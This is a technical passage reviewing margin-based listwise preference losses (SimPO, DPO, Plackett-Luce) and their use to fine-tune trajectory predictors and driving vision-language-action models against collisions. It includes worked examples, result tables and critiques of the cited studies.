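Their explanation is that the two terms respond to drift in opposite ways. The usual penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy bonus grows when the policy makes its own outputs less probable, so it rewards further movement. They ran each setting only once, on a single task, and the middle-sized model oddly did worst, but the contrast with the usual penalty was large.

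Why, then, does SimPO work on fixed data? Çağatan and Akgün suspect that the data and the margin together do some of the reference model's job. DPO has a margin of its own, which becomes visible when its score difference is split in two:

$$s(1)-s(2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y(1)\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y(2)\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y(1)\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y(2)\mid x)}$$

The second part takes the place of SimPO's γ, but it varies from pair to pair and can be negative. When Meng and colleagues added a fixed γ as well, DPO's win rate hardly changed on the base model (from 15.1% to 15.2%) and fell on the instruct model (from 26.8% to 23.0%).

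A margin alone does not prevent overoptimisation. Çağatan and Akgün also trained the smallest Pythia model with ordinary SimPO on fixed data. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every run overoptimised and larger margins made the problem worse, while at 2 × 10⁻⁷ training went well. This is relevant to the ranked loss because Azevedo and colleagues train on new candidates that their model produces as its parameters change, rather than on a fixed set.

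### The ranked loss

The models that Azevedo and colleagues fine-tune predict how the road users in a traffic scene will move. For each scene a model outputs K joint predictions and a probability for each, and an automatic cost ranks them. All the predictions cover the same length of time, so there is no need to normalise for length, and the score is simply

$$s(k)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y(k)\mid x)$$

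The researchers put this score into the Plackett-Luce loss and add kγ to the score of the candidate ranked k:

$$L_{\mathrm{rank}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(k)+k\gamma\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(s(j)+j\gamma\big)}\right]$$

At first sight this looks backwards, because the worst candidate gets the largest bonus. The bonus is a head start that the better candidates have to overcome. To see how large it is, divide the top and bottom of the fraction at stage k by the top. The loss at that stage becomes

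$$\ell_k=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}\exp\big(-[\,s(k)-s(j)-(j-k)\gamma\,]\big)\Big)$$

Each term compares the leading candidate with one candidate below it, using a margin of γ times their rank distance. If K = 2, there is only one term, and the stage loss is log(1 + exp(−(s(1) − s(2) − γ))) = −log σ(s(1) − s(2) − γ), which is the pairwise SimPO loss.

Another possible extension of SimPO requires the same margin γ over every lower-ranked candidate, which also reduces to SimPO when K = 2. For K > 2, fixed bonuses for each candidate cannot produce this constant margin, because if the bonuses of neighbours differ by γ, those of candidates two places apart differ by 2γ. Keeping the Plackett-Luce formula and spacing the bonuses equally therefore gives a margin that grows with rank distance.

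For the gradient, let p_k(j) be the share of candidate j in the softmax at stage k, with the bonuses included:

$$p_k(j)=\frac{\exp\big(s(j)+j\gamma\big)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K}\exp\big(s(i)+i\gamma\big)}$$

A training step then moves the parameters in the direction

$$-\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rank}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}p_k(j)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y(k)\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y(j)\mid x)\Big)\right]$$

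Each stage raises the score of its leading candidate and lowers the score of every candidate below it, with p_k(j) setting the strength of each comparison. The margin affects these updates only through p_k(j), by shifting weight towards candidates at the bottom of the ranking.

Suppose a policy gives three candidates, ranked from best to worst, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 2, their exponentiated scores are the squared probabilities 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Without a margin, the first stage has probability 0.25/0.38 = 0.658 and the second 0.09/0.13 = 0.692, which gives a loss of 0.79. Setting γ = 1 multiplies the exponentiated scores by e, e² and e³, giving 0.680, 0.665 and 0.803, so the last candidate now has the largest score at both stages. The stage probabilities drop to 0.316 and 0.453, and the loss rises to 1.94, although the policy has not changed.

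The next table adds γ = 5, a value that Azevedo and colleagues used. The pushes are on the scores, before the learning rate:

| | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.79 | 1.94 | 12.39 |
| Push on the first candidate | +0.34 | +0.68 | +1.00 |
| Push on the second | +0.07 | +0.24 | +0.97 |
| Push on the third | −0.41 | −0.92 | −1.97 |

With the largest margin, the second candidate rises almost as fast as the first, and the third falls to offset both. The margin added to the bottom candidate's score is so large that this candidate dominates the softmax at every stage. Training therefore begins by driving down the worst candidate and separates the better ones later. This order makes sense if the worst candidates are the ones with collisions.

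### How much separation γ requires

Two neighbouring candidates are exactly γ apart when the better one is exp(γ/β) times as probable as the other. With β = 2 and γ = 5, this factor is exp(2.5), or about 12. These factors multiply down the list, so with six candidates the first must be about 270,000 times as probable as the last. A model that just satisfied all these margins would give 92% of the probability to its first prediction and 7.5% to its second. Azevedo and colleagues used γ = 5 for two of their models and γ = 15 for a third, which raises the factor between neighbours to about 1,800.

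These values look extreme beside SimPO's because SimPO's factors apply to a typical token rather than a whole response. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO requires a factor of 1.65 per token, which amounts to about 5 × 10²¹ between two responses of 100 tokens each.

Suppose a developer applies the ranked loss to text, ranking all five responses in SimPO's recipe and keeping β = 2 and γ = 1. The best and worst responses are four places apart, so the best response's per-token probability must be 7.4 times the worst's to meet the margin, compared with 1.65 times in pairwise SimPO. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, the worst response's per-token probability would have to fall below 0.14. Wang and colleagues found that their model lost much of its accuracy in maths when training pushed low-ranked solutions down too hard. Dividing γ by K − 1 would keep the margin between the best and worst responses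 the same as in the pairwise loss.

The margin is a soft target, though. When every candidate leads the next by exactly γ, the bonuses cancel the leads, and the candidates remaining at each stage are equally likely to be chosen. The loss is then log K!, which is 1.79 for three candidates and 6.58 for six, and the first candidate still gets an upward push of 1 − 1/K. Training therefore keeps widening the gaps beyond γ, with decreasing force, but the loss doesn't guarantee that they reach γ. In the worked example with γ = 1, the first candidate leads the second by 1.02, while the second leads the third by only 0.81.

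### What the margin does to the probabilities

With γ above zero, the expression inside the logarithm is no longer a probability distribution over rankings. For two candidates with equal scores and γ = 1, each order has a value of σ(−1), or about 0.27, so the values add up to 0.54 instead of 1. For three candidates with equal scores and the same γ, the values of the six orders add up to about 0.15.

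*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that Plackett-Luce probabilities sum to one over all orderings, using the fact that each candidate has the same weight in every ordering. The bonus kγ breaks this condition because it makes a candidate's weight depend on its place in the ranking being evaluated. Meng and colleagues note that statisticians call such a term "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models. However, SimPO gives the advantage to the loser once the result is known, whereas the home team in sport is known before the match.

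The Bradley-Terry model is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each score and preferring the candidate with the higher total. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* that σ(s(1) − s(2) − γ) is then the probability that the first candidate's noisy score exceeds the second's by more than γ. The missing probability is the chance that the two noisy scores lie within γ of each other, which is 0.46 in the example with two equal candidates and γ = 1. For a full ranking, the formula likewise gives the probability that every candidate's noisy score exceeds the next one's by more than γ.

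When judges are noisy, a margin distorts the preference proportions that the model learns. Suppose 73% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. Without a margin, the best-fitting scores reproduce the 73%. With γ = 1, the scores that minimise the loss imply that 84% prefer A. Rankings computed from a fixed formula avoid this problem because the formula gives the same result every time. For these rankings, the more pressing issue is whether the required gaps are the right size.

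### Equal steps or measured gaps

A ranking does not record how close its members are. For example, three predicted trajectories might miss the true end point by 1.0, 1.1 and 6.0 metres. The rank-distance margin is the same for both adjacent pairs. At β = 2 and γ = 5, it requires the first prediction to be 12 times as probable as the second, and the second to be 12 times as probable as the third, even though the first two errors differ by only 0.1 metres and the last two by 4.9 metres.

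The bonus could instead be proportional to cost, replacing kγ with a constant times the cost of candidate k. If the constant keeps the same total distance between first and last, the required factors become 1.1 for the first step and 134 for the second. This requires more separation where the costs differ more, but makes the loss sensitive to the scale of the cost. For example, a heavy fixed penalty for collisions would make every other difference small by comparison, whereas the ranking stays the same however large the penalty becomes.

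Azevedo and colleagues did not compare the two. They varied γ and found that without it, fine-tuning made predicted collisions more frequent, which they take as support for scaling the margin with rank distance. The result shows that their loss needs a margin, but a constant margin or one based on costs might have worked as well. To reduce near-ties, they left a scene out of training if its best and worst predictions had similar costs, unless it contained a collision. In the remaining scenes, two predictions ranked next to each other can still have almost equal costs.

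Some evidence on margins based on measured gaps comes from training with pairs. Amini and colleagues set the margin in DPO to an increasing function of the difference between two external scores, such as ratings of sentiment or toxicity. PRO's temperature uses similar information, but it multiplies the model's scores by the gap, while this method subtracts the margin from the difference between them. Amini and colleagues tested the method by steering GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, towards positive film reviews. Among the runs with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and distance from the starting model, all used the margin when there were 5,000 training pairs, and two-thirds did when there were 7,500. They compared the method with plain DPO, which has no added margin, so the results don't show whether a margin based on measured gaps works better than a fixed one.

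Two later methods adapt SimPO's fixed margin to each pair in opposite directions, using the policy's own scores instead of an external rating. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) give larger margins to pairs that the policy already separates clearly and smaller ones to pairs that it scores almost equally, which they found were most of the training pairs. They reason that a pair with nearly equal scores may well have the wrong label, so the policy should not learn too much from it. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, this raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate from 20.7% with SimPO to 22.9%.

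Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, read a small lead as a mistake that still needs correcting. They object that a fixed margin spends effort on pairs the policy has already learned. AMaPO (Adaptive Margin-attached Preference Optimization) compares the lead d of each pair with the mean μ and standard deviation τ of the leads in the current training batch:

$$g=\max\Big(\frac{\mu-d}{\tau}\,\mu,\;0\Big),\qquad \gamma=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } g=0\\ \beta\exp(g) & \text{if } g>0\end{cases}$$

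Pairs with an above-average lead get no margin. Below the average, the margin grows quickly as the lead shrinks. Suppose the mean lead is 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and β is 3, which is about the best value in AMaPO's tests. A pair with a lead of 1.1 gets no margin and trains with 25% of the maximum weight. A pair with a lead of 0.9 gets a margin of 3.7 and trains with 94%. A pair in the wrong order gets a far larger margin, but its weight cannot go above 100%. In this example, the weight is therefore already close to its maximum just below the average. The formula also relies on the average lead being positive. If most of a batch is in the wrong order and μ is negative, the pairs with the better leads get the margin.

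AMaPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four setups, by 1.4 to 4.4 points. In the ablations by Deng and colleagues, the full method beat every reduced version on this measure with the base version of Llama-3-8B, but three of the four reduced versions beat it with the instruct version. The best of these, at 48.6% against 46.1%, kept a margin on pairs the policy had already learned, which AMaPO was meant to avoid. However, that version scored lower than the full method on MT-Bench, at 6.7 against 7.2.

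Both directions improved on a fixed margin, so the policy's lead is evidently an ambiguous signal. A small lead can mean a bad label, a near-tie or a real mistake, and each calls for a different response. When a program ranks candidates by a cost, the cost gap helps distinguish these cases. If the gap is large and the program computes the cost correctly, a small lead is a mistake and AMaPO's extra push makes sense. If the gap is only ten centimetres, the policy has little to learn from the pair, and neither rank distance nor the policy's scores would show this.

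## Vehicle trajectory predictions ranked by a collision cost

To plan its own path, a self-driving car has to predict how nearby road users will move. It does this with a trajectory predictor, a model that takes in a map of the lanes and the road users' recent positions, speeds and headings. For each road user, the model outputs K possible future paths and a probability for each. In Argoverse 2, a public dataset for this task, the predictor is given 5 seconds of recorded traffic and forecasts the next 6 seconds, at ten positions per second.

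Azevedo and colleagues could train on rankings without human labels because a program can score these forecasts. The recording shows where every vehicle went, and a forecast that puts two vehicles in the same spot at the same time is almost certainly wrong.

### Pairing separate predictions into joint scenes

Marginal predictors forecast each vehicle on its own, while joint predictors model how the vehicles will interact. Marginal predictors are simpler and usually more accurate for a single vehicle, but their forecasts for different vehicles may conflict. *FJMP* (Rowe, Ethier and colleagues, 2022) points out that the most likely paths of two vehicles may collide, although real drivers would probably negotiate. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two cars predicted to cross an intersection at the same time. A self-driving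 car that relied on such a forecast might brake too hard or plan an unsafe manoeuvre.

Suppose a predictor gives car A a 60% chance of driving on and a 40% chance of giving way, and gives car B 70% and 30%. Each forecast is reasonable by itself. Azevedo and colleagues build joint scenes by putting every vehicle's most likely prediction into the first scene, every vehicle's second most likely into the second, and so on. Here both cars drive on and collide in the first scene, and both give way in the second. The two sensible outcomes, in which one car drives on and the other gives way, do not appear.

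Each joint scene is one candidate, and computing the loss requires its probability. Azevedo and colleagues average the logits (the raw numbers that a softmax turns into probabilities) of the predictions in the scene. In the example, this gives the first scene 65% and the second 35%. Multiplying the two cars' probabilities, as if the drivers acted independently, would give 78% and 22% after rescaling. The difference grows with the number of vehicles. With ten vehicles at 60% and 40% each, multiplication makes the first scene 58 times as probable as the second, while averaging keeps the ratio at 1.5. Averaging also spreads the training signal evenly over the scene, so if two of the ten vehicles collide, the loss lowers the logits of all ten predictions by the same amount.

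Pairing by order is crude but takes little computation. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead searched for the K combinations with the highest product of probabilities. Six predictions for each of ten vehicles allow about 60 million combinations, and even with a shortcut the search increased the running time from 16 to 32 milliseconds per scene. In the example with two cars, this search would still rank the collision first, but the second scene would be sensible, with A waiting while B drives on.

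When the cars' predictions are paired in order of probability, a small change in probability can remove a collision without changing any predicted path. If training lowers car A's chance of driving on from 60% to 45%, giving way becomes A's most likely prediction. The first scene then has A waiting while B drives on, and the second has the reverse.

### The preference cost

The program ranks the K scenes by a preference cost C, lowest first. The cost adds a measure of error to a penalty for vehicles that come too close:

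$$C=\mathrm{avgFDE}+\lambda R$$

The first term is the average final displacement error, the distance between a vehicle's predicted and actual end points, averaged over the vehicles in the scene. The rest of the path does not affect it. In a scene with two cars, if the forecast misses one car's end point by 1 metre and the other's by 3, the term is 2.

The second term, R, is the repeller cost that Jiang, Cornman and colleagues (2023), in *MotionDiffuser*, introduced to keep generated trajectories apart. It compares the distance d between every pair of vehicles i and j, at every time step t, with a radius r:

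$$a_{ij}(t)=\max\Big(1-\frac{d_{ij}(t)}{r},\;0\Big),\qquad R=\frac{\text{sum of all } a_{ij}(t)}{\text{number of } a_{ij}(t) \text{ above zero}+\epsilon}$$

A pair further apart than r has no penalty. Within r, the penalty rises steadily as the two positions get closer, reaching 1 when they coincide. R is the mean of the penalties above zero, and the tiny number ε prevents division by zero when there are none.

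Azevedo and colleagues do not state their radius, so this example uses the 5 metres that Jiang and colleagues used. If two cars come within 4, 2 and 4 metres of each other at three successive time steps and otherwise stay well apart, the penalties are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and R is 0.33. Multiplying R by λ, which Azevedo and colleagues set to 1,000, gives 333. If the end points are off by 2 metres on average, the scene's total cost is 335. A scene in which the cars keep their distance but the end points are off by 10 metres has a cost of only 10, so it ranks higher.

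When the radius is wide, a high λ does not guarantee a low rank for scenes with collisions, contrary to what Azevedo and colleagues write. R is an average, so mild penalties dilute severe ones. Suppose two cars pass within half a metre of each other at one time step, which gives a penalty of 0.9, while another pair drives 4.5 metres apart for nine time steps, with a penalty of 0.1 at each. R is 0.18. A scene with no collision, in which a single pair comes within 3.5 metres once, has an R of 0.3 and ranks below the scene with the collision. A radius close to 1 metre would largely avoid the problem, as would using the largest penalty instead of the mean.

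### Choosing scenes and renewing the candidates

Most recorded traffic is uneventful, and the K forecasts for it may be almost equally good. If six candidates have costs between 2.0 and 2.4, their order is close to arbitrary, so training on it would mostly add noise. Azevedo and colleagues therefore kept a scene only if some candidate contained a collision, defined as two road users coming within 1 metre of each other, or if the highest and lowest costs differed by more than a threshold. The threshold was 2.5 for Argoverse 2 and 1.0 for INTERACTION, an easier dataset with forecasts of only 3 seconds. With λ at 1,000, a difference of 0.0025 in R is enough to reach the higher threshold. The filter kept about 15% of the training data, or some 30,000 scenes from Argoverse 2, and the researchers fine-tuned on these for five passes.

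A language model can calculate the probability of any text, so preference data for chatbots can consist of stored responses and their rankings. Most trajectory predictors, however, output K paths with K probabilities and cannot assign a probability to any other path. The candidates must therefore come from the current model at each training step, and the program ranks the new set each time. This keeps the training signal relevant to the model's current mistakes, but it rules out learning from a fixed set of good and bad paths.

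Other designs avoid this limit. *VL-DPO* (2026) fine-tunes a predictor using preferences from a vision-language model. The predictor builds a path from a sequence of discrete movement tokens, much as a language model builds a sentence. But it predicts only the self-driving car's own path, so there are no joint scenes to make consistent.

Because all paths have the same number of time steps, SimPO's division by length would only have rescaled β.

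### Results on three datasets

The experiments cover four models. QCNet is a marginal predictor, and *QCNeXt* (2023), which presents its successor, explains that QCNet's decoder does not account for how vehicles will interact in the future. Rowe and colleagues' FJMP is a joint predictor that first forecasts the vehicle likely to influence the others and then forecasts their reactions. Azevedo and colleagues call a version without this ordering FJMP-Marginal, although Rowe and colleagues trained it with a loss on whole scenes. BeTop, from *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2024), is another joint predictor, whose training labels use braid theory, the mathematics of intertwined strands, to describe how paths cross.

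Two of the three measures count collisions among the six most probable scenes. The collision rate is the share of scenes in which any two road users come within 1 metre of each other. The weighted collision rate weights each of these scenes by its probability. If one scene in six has a collision and the model gives it a probability of 2%, the collision rate is 17% and the weighted rate is 2%. The third measure is the average final displacement error of the best of the six scenes.

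The table gives both collision rates per 1,000 and the error in metres, before and after fine-tuning. The percentages follow from the rounded figures shown:

| Dataset and model | Collision rate | Weighted collision rate | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, QCNet | 8.64 → 6.29 (−27%) | 2.86 → 1.23 (−57%) | 1.366 → 1.375 (+0.7%) |
| Argoverse 2, FJMP-Marginal | 28.43 → 26.52 (−7%) | 25.43 → 14.29 (−44%) | 2.128 → 2.199 (+3.3%) |
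| Argoverse 2, FJMP-Joint | 25.34 → 25.20 (−0.6%) | 29.40 → 27.83 (−5%) | 2.013 → 2.020 (+0.3%) |
| Waymo, BeTop | 12.81 → 8.14 (−36%) | 11.55 → 7.24 (−37%) | 4.153 → 4.453 (+7.2%) |
| INTERACTION, FJMP-Marginal | 0.16 → 0.14 (−13%) | 0.10 → 0.09 (−10%) | 0.616 → 0.617 (+0.2%) |
| INTERACTION, FJMP-Joint | 0.10 → 0.08 (−20%) | 0.10 → 0.09 (−10%) | 0.633 → 0.745 (+18%) |

Azevedo and colleagues print an increase of 9% for FJMP-Marginal's error on Argoverse 2, but their own figures give 3.3%.

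QCNet has the best result. Its colliding candidates fell from about 1,300 to 940 on the roughly 25,000 validation scenes, while its error rose by 9 millimetres. BeTop's colliding candidates fell by a larger percentage, but the error in its 8-second forecasts rose by 30 centimetres.

The INTERACTION results show almost nothing about collisions. Rowe and colleagues report 11,794 scenes in its validation set, which makes 70,764 candidates at six per scene. The collision rates and the drops of 9% and 14% that Azevedo and colleagues report fit a fall from 11 colliding candidates to 10 for FJMP-Marginal and from 7 to 6 for FJMP-Joint, whose error grew by 11 centimetres. Azevedo and colleagues give no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of one colliding candidate could easily be chance.

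Comparing the weighted and unweighted collision rates shows how each model improved. The ratio of weighted to unweighted would be 100% if a model gave colliding scenes the same probability as the others, and it falls as the model gives them less. QCNet's ratio was already only a third before fine-tuning, and it fell to a fifth. FJMP-Marginal's fell from 89% to 54%, so most of its gain came from giving collisions less probability, while it still predicted nearly as many. BeTop's ratio stayed at about 90%, so its weighted rate fell because fewer of its scenes had collisions.

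The loss acts on the probabilities, and the paths affect it only through the ranking, which supplies no gradient. Fine-tuning can still remove collisions, partly through the re-pairing described earlier. In one scene that Azevedo and colleagues illustrate, two vehicles collided in the third and fourth candidates before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the candidates combined the vehicles' predictions differently and the collisions disappeared, although the same two vehicles still came unrealistically close in the sixth candidate. The paths also shifted slightly, presumably because the network uses many of the same parameters for paths and probabilities.

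On the Argoverse 2 validation scenes that pass the training filter, FJMP-Marginal's collision rate fell by 29% and its weighted rate by 56%. These figures may overstate the improvement, because the filter keeps every scene in which the model predicts a collision. If the researchers applied it to the predictions from before fine-tuning, these scenes contained all of the model's colliding candidates, about 4,260. A 29% cut removes about 1,240 of them, but the total over all scenes fell by only about 290. Fine-tuning would then have added about 950 colliding candidates in scenes that had none before.

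The results also depend on how a collision is defined. The 1-metre rule compares the positions of vehicles' centres and ignores their size, but two cars that are 2 metres wide touch side by side when their centres are 2 metres apart. Azevedo and colleagues used the rule because it is the convention for Argoverse 2, which does not record the sizes of vehicles. INTERACTION does record them, and Rowe and colleagues used a collision check based on vehicle width there. They found collisions in 0.4% of the simpler model's scenes and 0.3% of the full model's. For slightly modified versions of the same models, the rates under the 1-metre rule are 0.016% and 0.010%, so the rule probably misses more than nine collisions in ten. Fine-tuning QCNet and BeTop made the largest overlaps rarer, but its effect on other collisions is unknown.

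The method still compares well with another remedy. Konstantinidis and colleagues retrained a marginal predictor on Argoverse 2 with a loss on whole scenes, which trains the model to predict all the vehicles correctly at once. Their collision rate, measured per road user instead of per scene, fell only from 0.94% to 0.93%, and the displacement error rose by 2%. Changes to the network's design helped more, cutting the collision rate to 0.85%. Azevedo and colleagues got a larger relative reduction without changing QCNet's design or adding computation when the model runs, though the two studies used different models and measures.

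### More candidates, and models that repeat themselves

With only six predictions per vehicle, every available combination may bring two vehicles close together, and reranking the combinations cannot fix this. Azevedo and colleagues therefore had QCNet produce more joint scenes, fine-tuned it on the longer rankings and evaluated the six most probable scenes as before. The benefit grew with the number of candidates, from a 27% reduction in the collision rate with six to a 64% reduction with 15.

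The extra candidates supply more behaviours to combine, and they also give the model more low ranks for the bad combinations. A colliding scene that drops to seventh place or below no longer counts. The margin strongly encourages this, because at β = 2 and γ = 5 it is set so that the first scene should be about 3 million times as probable as the seventh. The test changed the supply of behaviours and the length of the ranking together, so it does not separate their effects.

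Extra candidates help only if they differ. The FJMP models suffered from mode collapse, in which a model's predictions all follow nearly the same path. If all six predictions for car A have it driving on at almost the same speed, and all six for car B do too, every pairing ends in a collision and ranking can't produce a safe one. Azevedo and colleagues attribute the small improvements in both FJMP models to mode collapse.

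It probably comes from winner-takes-all training, in which the loss compares the recorded future with the closest of the K predictions and updates only that one. Rowe and colleagues tried giving each prediction its own output weights, as an earlier model had done. Training quickly settled on one prediction, and the weights behind the others never received a gradient. On INTERACTION, 23% of the resulting scenes had collisions, compared with 1% when the predictions shared weights and a label specified which one to produce. Some collapse seems to remain even then, judging by the examples that Azevedo and colleagues show. They expect better results from designs like QCNet and BeTop, which start each prediction from a different anchor or intended destination.

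### What happens without the margin

Azevedo and colleagues varied γ on QCNet with six candidates and β = 2. The changes are relative to the model before fine-tuning:

| γ | Collision rate | Weighted collision rate | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8.64 | 2.86 | 1.366 |
| 0 | 28.75 (+233%) | 16.52 (+478%) | 1.741 (+27%) |
| 2 | 9.87 (+14%) | 2.07 (−28%) | 1.373 (+0.5%) |
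| 5 | 6.29 (−27%) | 1.23 (−57%) | 1.375 (+0.7%) |
| 7 | 5.92 (−31%) | 0.81 (−72%) | 1.401 (+2.6%) |
| 10 | 5.41 (−37%) | 0.87 (−70%) | 1.450 (+6.1%) |

Above γ = 2, a larger margin reduces collisions but increases error, and the trade-off gets worse at higher margins. Going from 7 to 10 removes half a collision per 1,000 scenes but adds 5 centimetres of error, and the weighted rate gets slightly worse. Azevedo and colleagues put the useful range at 5 to 15, although they tried 15 only on FJMP.

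Without a margin, fine-tuning more than tripled the collision rate. This is surprising, since the program still ranked collisions last and the loss still rewarded the model for agreeing with the ranking. With γ = 0, the loss is the plain Plackett-Luce loss on log-probabilities, which Çağatan and Akgün derived from maximum entropy, so the version that failed was the one with a theoretical justification. Azevedo and colleagues call the margin crucial but do not explain why fine-tuning failed without it.

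One conjecture is that the plain loss makes the probabilities too even. The ranking depends on what the drivers did, which the model cannot predict with certainty. Suppose a scene has two candidates and the first is better in 60% of similar scenes. A well-calibrated predictor gives it a probability of 0.6. But β = 2 doubles the difference in log-probability, so a probability of only 0.55 is enough to match the 60% under the plain loss, and training will tend towards that value. With γ = 2 the loss is lowest at 0.67, and with γ = 5 at 0.90.

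Flatter probabilities would be especially damaging here because they would disrupt the pairing. When a vehicle's six predictions are almost equally probable, tiny errors determine their order, and the order determines which predictions share a scene. Nearly random pairing would produce more collisions and larger joint errors, as the experiment found. The collision rates also support this conjecture. At γ = 0, colliding scenes had 57% of an equal share of the probability, up from 33% before fine-tuning, whereas their share fell with every positive margin. Training with β = 1 and no margin, where the loss is lowest at exactly 0.6, would test the conjecture directly. If it is right, most of the damage should disappear. Azevedo and colleagues report no such run, and other explanations are possible, such as a drift in the predicted paths.

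### Ranking by distance alone

Azevedo and colleagues also tested λ = 0, which ranks predictions only by how far their end points are from the real ones. QCNet's collision rate fell to 6.02 per 1,000, slightly below the 6.29 it reached with λ at 1,000, while its weighted rate was 1.30 instead of 1.23. The collision term in the cost therefore made almost no difference to collision rates, at least on this model.

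The researchers preferred λ = 1,000 because it seemed to preserve accuracy. Their comparison lists an error of 1.366 metres with this setting and 1.381 without the safety term. The 1.366 is probably a mistake, because it is QCNet's error before fine-tuning and the rest of the paper gives 1.375 for the same settings. Using 1.375 reduces the advantage from 15 millimetres to 6.

Distance is probably enough because real drivers rarely collide, so a scene in which every vehicle ends up near its recorded end point will seldom contain a crash. At the crossing, if car A went first and B waited, the scene in which both drive on puts B far beyond its recorded end point, so it ranks low even without a collision penalty.

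Winner-takes-all training may explain why there was so much left to gain from ranking by distance. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that one of their models, trained this way, predicted vehicles that suddenly drove backwards or stopped, because the loss penalises only the best prediction. A ranking gives all K predictions a training signal, and this could be the first time many of them have been compared with what the vehicle actually did. If so, much of the benefit comes from using the full list and little from the choice of a safety cost, though this is also a conjecture.

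The two costs can disagree. If two predicted cars pass through the same point at the same moment but finish in the right places, the repeller penalises the collision while the end-point error does not. The repeller can also penalise a correct forecast. With a radius of 5 metres, two cars travelling side by side in lanes 3.5 metres apart have an R of 0.3, which adds 300 to the cost, so a scene that reproduces their paths exactly would rank below one that sends a car 50 metres astray. Real drivers also sometimes pass dangerously close to each other, and a predictor that has learned to treat this as improbable would give a self-driving car less warning of it. A small radius reduces both problems.

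### Minimising the cost directly

The cost is differentiable, so a developer could fine-tune the model to minimise it directly, without ranking the predictions. When Azevedo and colleagues tried this, the predicted paths collapsed onto the vehicles' current positions, as if nothing in the scene would move.

They do not analyse the cause, but the weights in the formula may explain it. With λ = 1,000, cutting R by 0.01 lowers the cost as much as cutting the average error by 10 metres. Vehicles that stay where they are can't run into each other, and their current positions are normally far enough apart to keep R low. Suppose one of ten vehicles travels 50 metres. A forecast that leaves it standing adds 5 metres to the average error, but a reduction of 0.005 in R offsets this. The cost has no term that penalises paths that don't look like driving.

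Ranking removes this exchange rate because the size of the penalty doesn't affect the gradient. The ranked loss also mainly shifts probability among forecasts that the model learned from real traffic, rather than changing the paths directly, so the paths keep realistic shapes.

Jiang and colleagues had the same problem with a different cost, one that pulls each path towards a chosen end point. When they adjusted finished paths to minimise it, the best prediction came within 1 centimetre of the target, but its average error along the way rose from 1.26 to 4.56 metres. They avoided this by applying the cost while their model was generating the path, so every step also had to follow what the model had learned about driving. Applied this way, the repeller cut overlaps between vehicles from 5.9% to 0.8% and raised the average error by only 10 centimetres.

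## Driving actions and text responses ranked by risk

Azevedo and colleagues ranked the forecasts their model produced. In *Safety-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models via Plackett-Luce Preference Learning with NLL Regularization*, Li, Thompson and colleagues instead created rankings by taking a good action and deliberately making worse versions of it. The vision-language-action model they trained takes in camera images, laser scans and a navigation instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and outputs steering, throttle and brake commands. Because it controls the car directly, its mistakes include running red lights and ignoring pedestrians. The training method, PL-DPO-NLL, uses the listwise DPO loss with a β that depends on the scene, and adds a term that keeps the expert's action probable.

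### Worse versions of expert driving

Li and colleagues recorded 142,484 frames of driving in Town01, one of the maps in the CARLA driving simulator, and built 51,124 rankings from them. The expert action, which the simulator generates, always ranks first. It is followed by two or three rejected actions, which a program made by altering the expert action. About 68% of the rejected actions leave the route, for example by steering wrongly in a turn, 48% involve a wrong speed, and 15% ignore a traffic light or a pedestrian. Some actions have more than one of these faults.

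Each rejected action has one of four risk levels (low, medium, high or critical), and these levels determine the order of the rejected actions in the ranking. At a red light, slowing down without stopping is a medium risk, and driving through at full speed is critical. The loss uses only the order, so a medium action followed by a critical one counts the same as a medium action followed by a high one. Li and colleagues do not explain how they order two rejected actions with the same risk level.

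In early tests the model tended to drive straight on at junctions whatever the instruction, because ordinary driving made up two-thirds of the data. The researchers therefore duplicated frames with turns and removed much of the ordinary driving. They also gave each type of scene its own β:

| Scene | Rankings | Share | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 20,528 | 40.2% | 0.35 |
| Normal driving | 14,220 | 27.8% | 0.12 |
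| Braking needed | 7,497 | 14.7% | 0.25 |
| Slowing needed | 3,090 | 6.0% | 0.20 |
| Junction | 2,845 | 5.6% | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian | 1,577 | 3.1% | 0.35 |
| Red light | 1,367 | 2.7% | 0.35 |

Turns account for 87% of the rankings with the highest β, so in practice this setting mostly teaches the model to follow the route.

### Strengthening preferences with β or with a margin

The full loss is

$$L=L_{\mathrm{list}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y(1)\mid x)\big],\qquad s(k)=\beta(x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y(k)\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y(k)\mid x)}$$

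All candidates in a scene have the same β, so the normaliser Z(x) still cancels. Li and colleagues reason that a higher β enforces stricter distinctions, and that a β of 0.35 makes the gradient 2.9 times as large as a β of 0.12 does.

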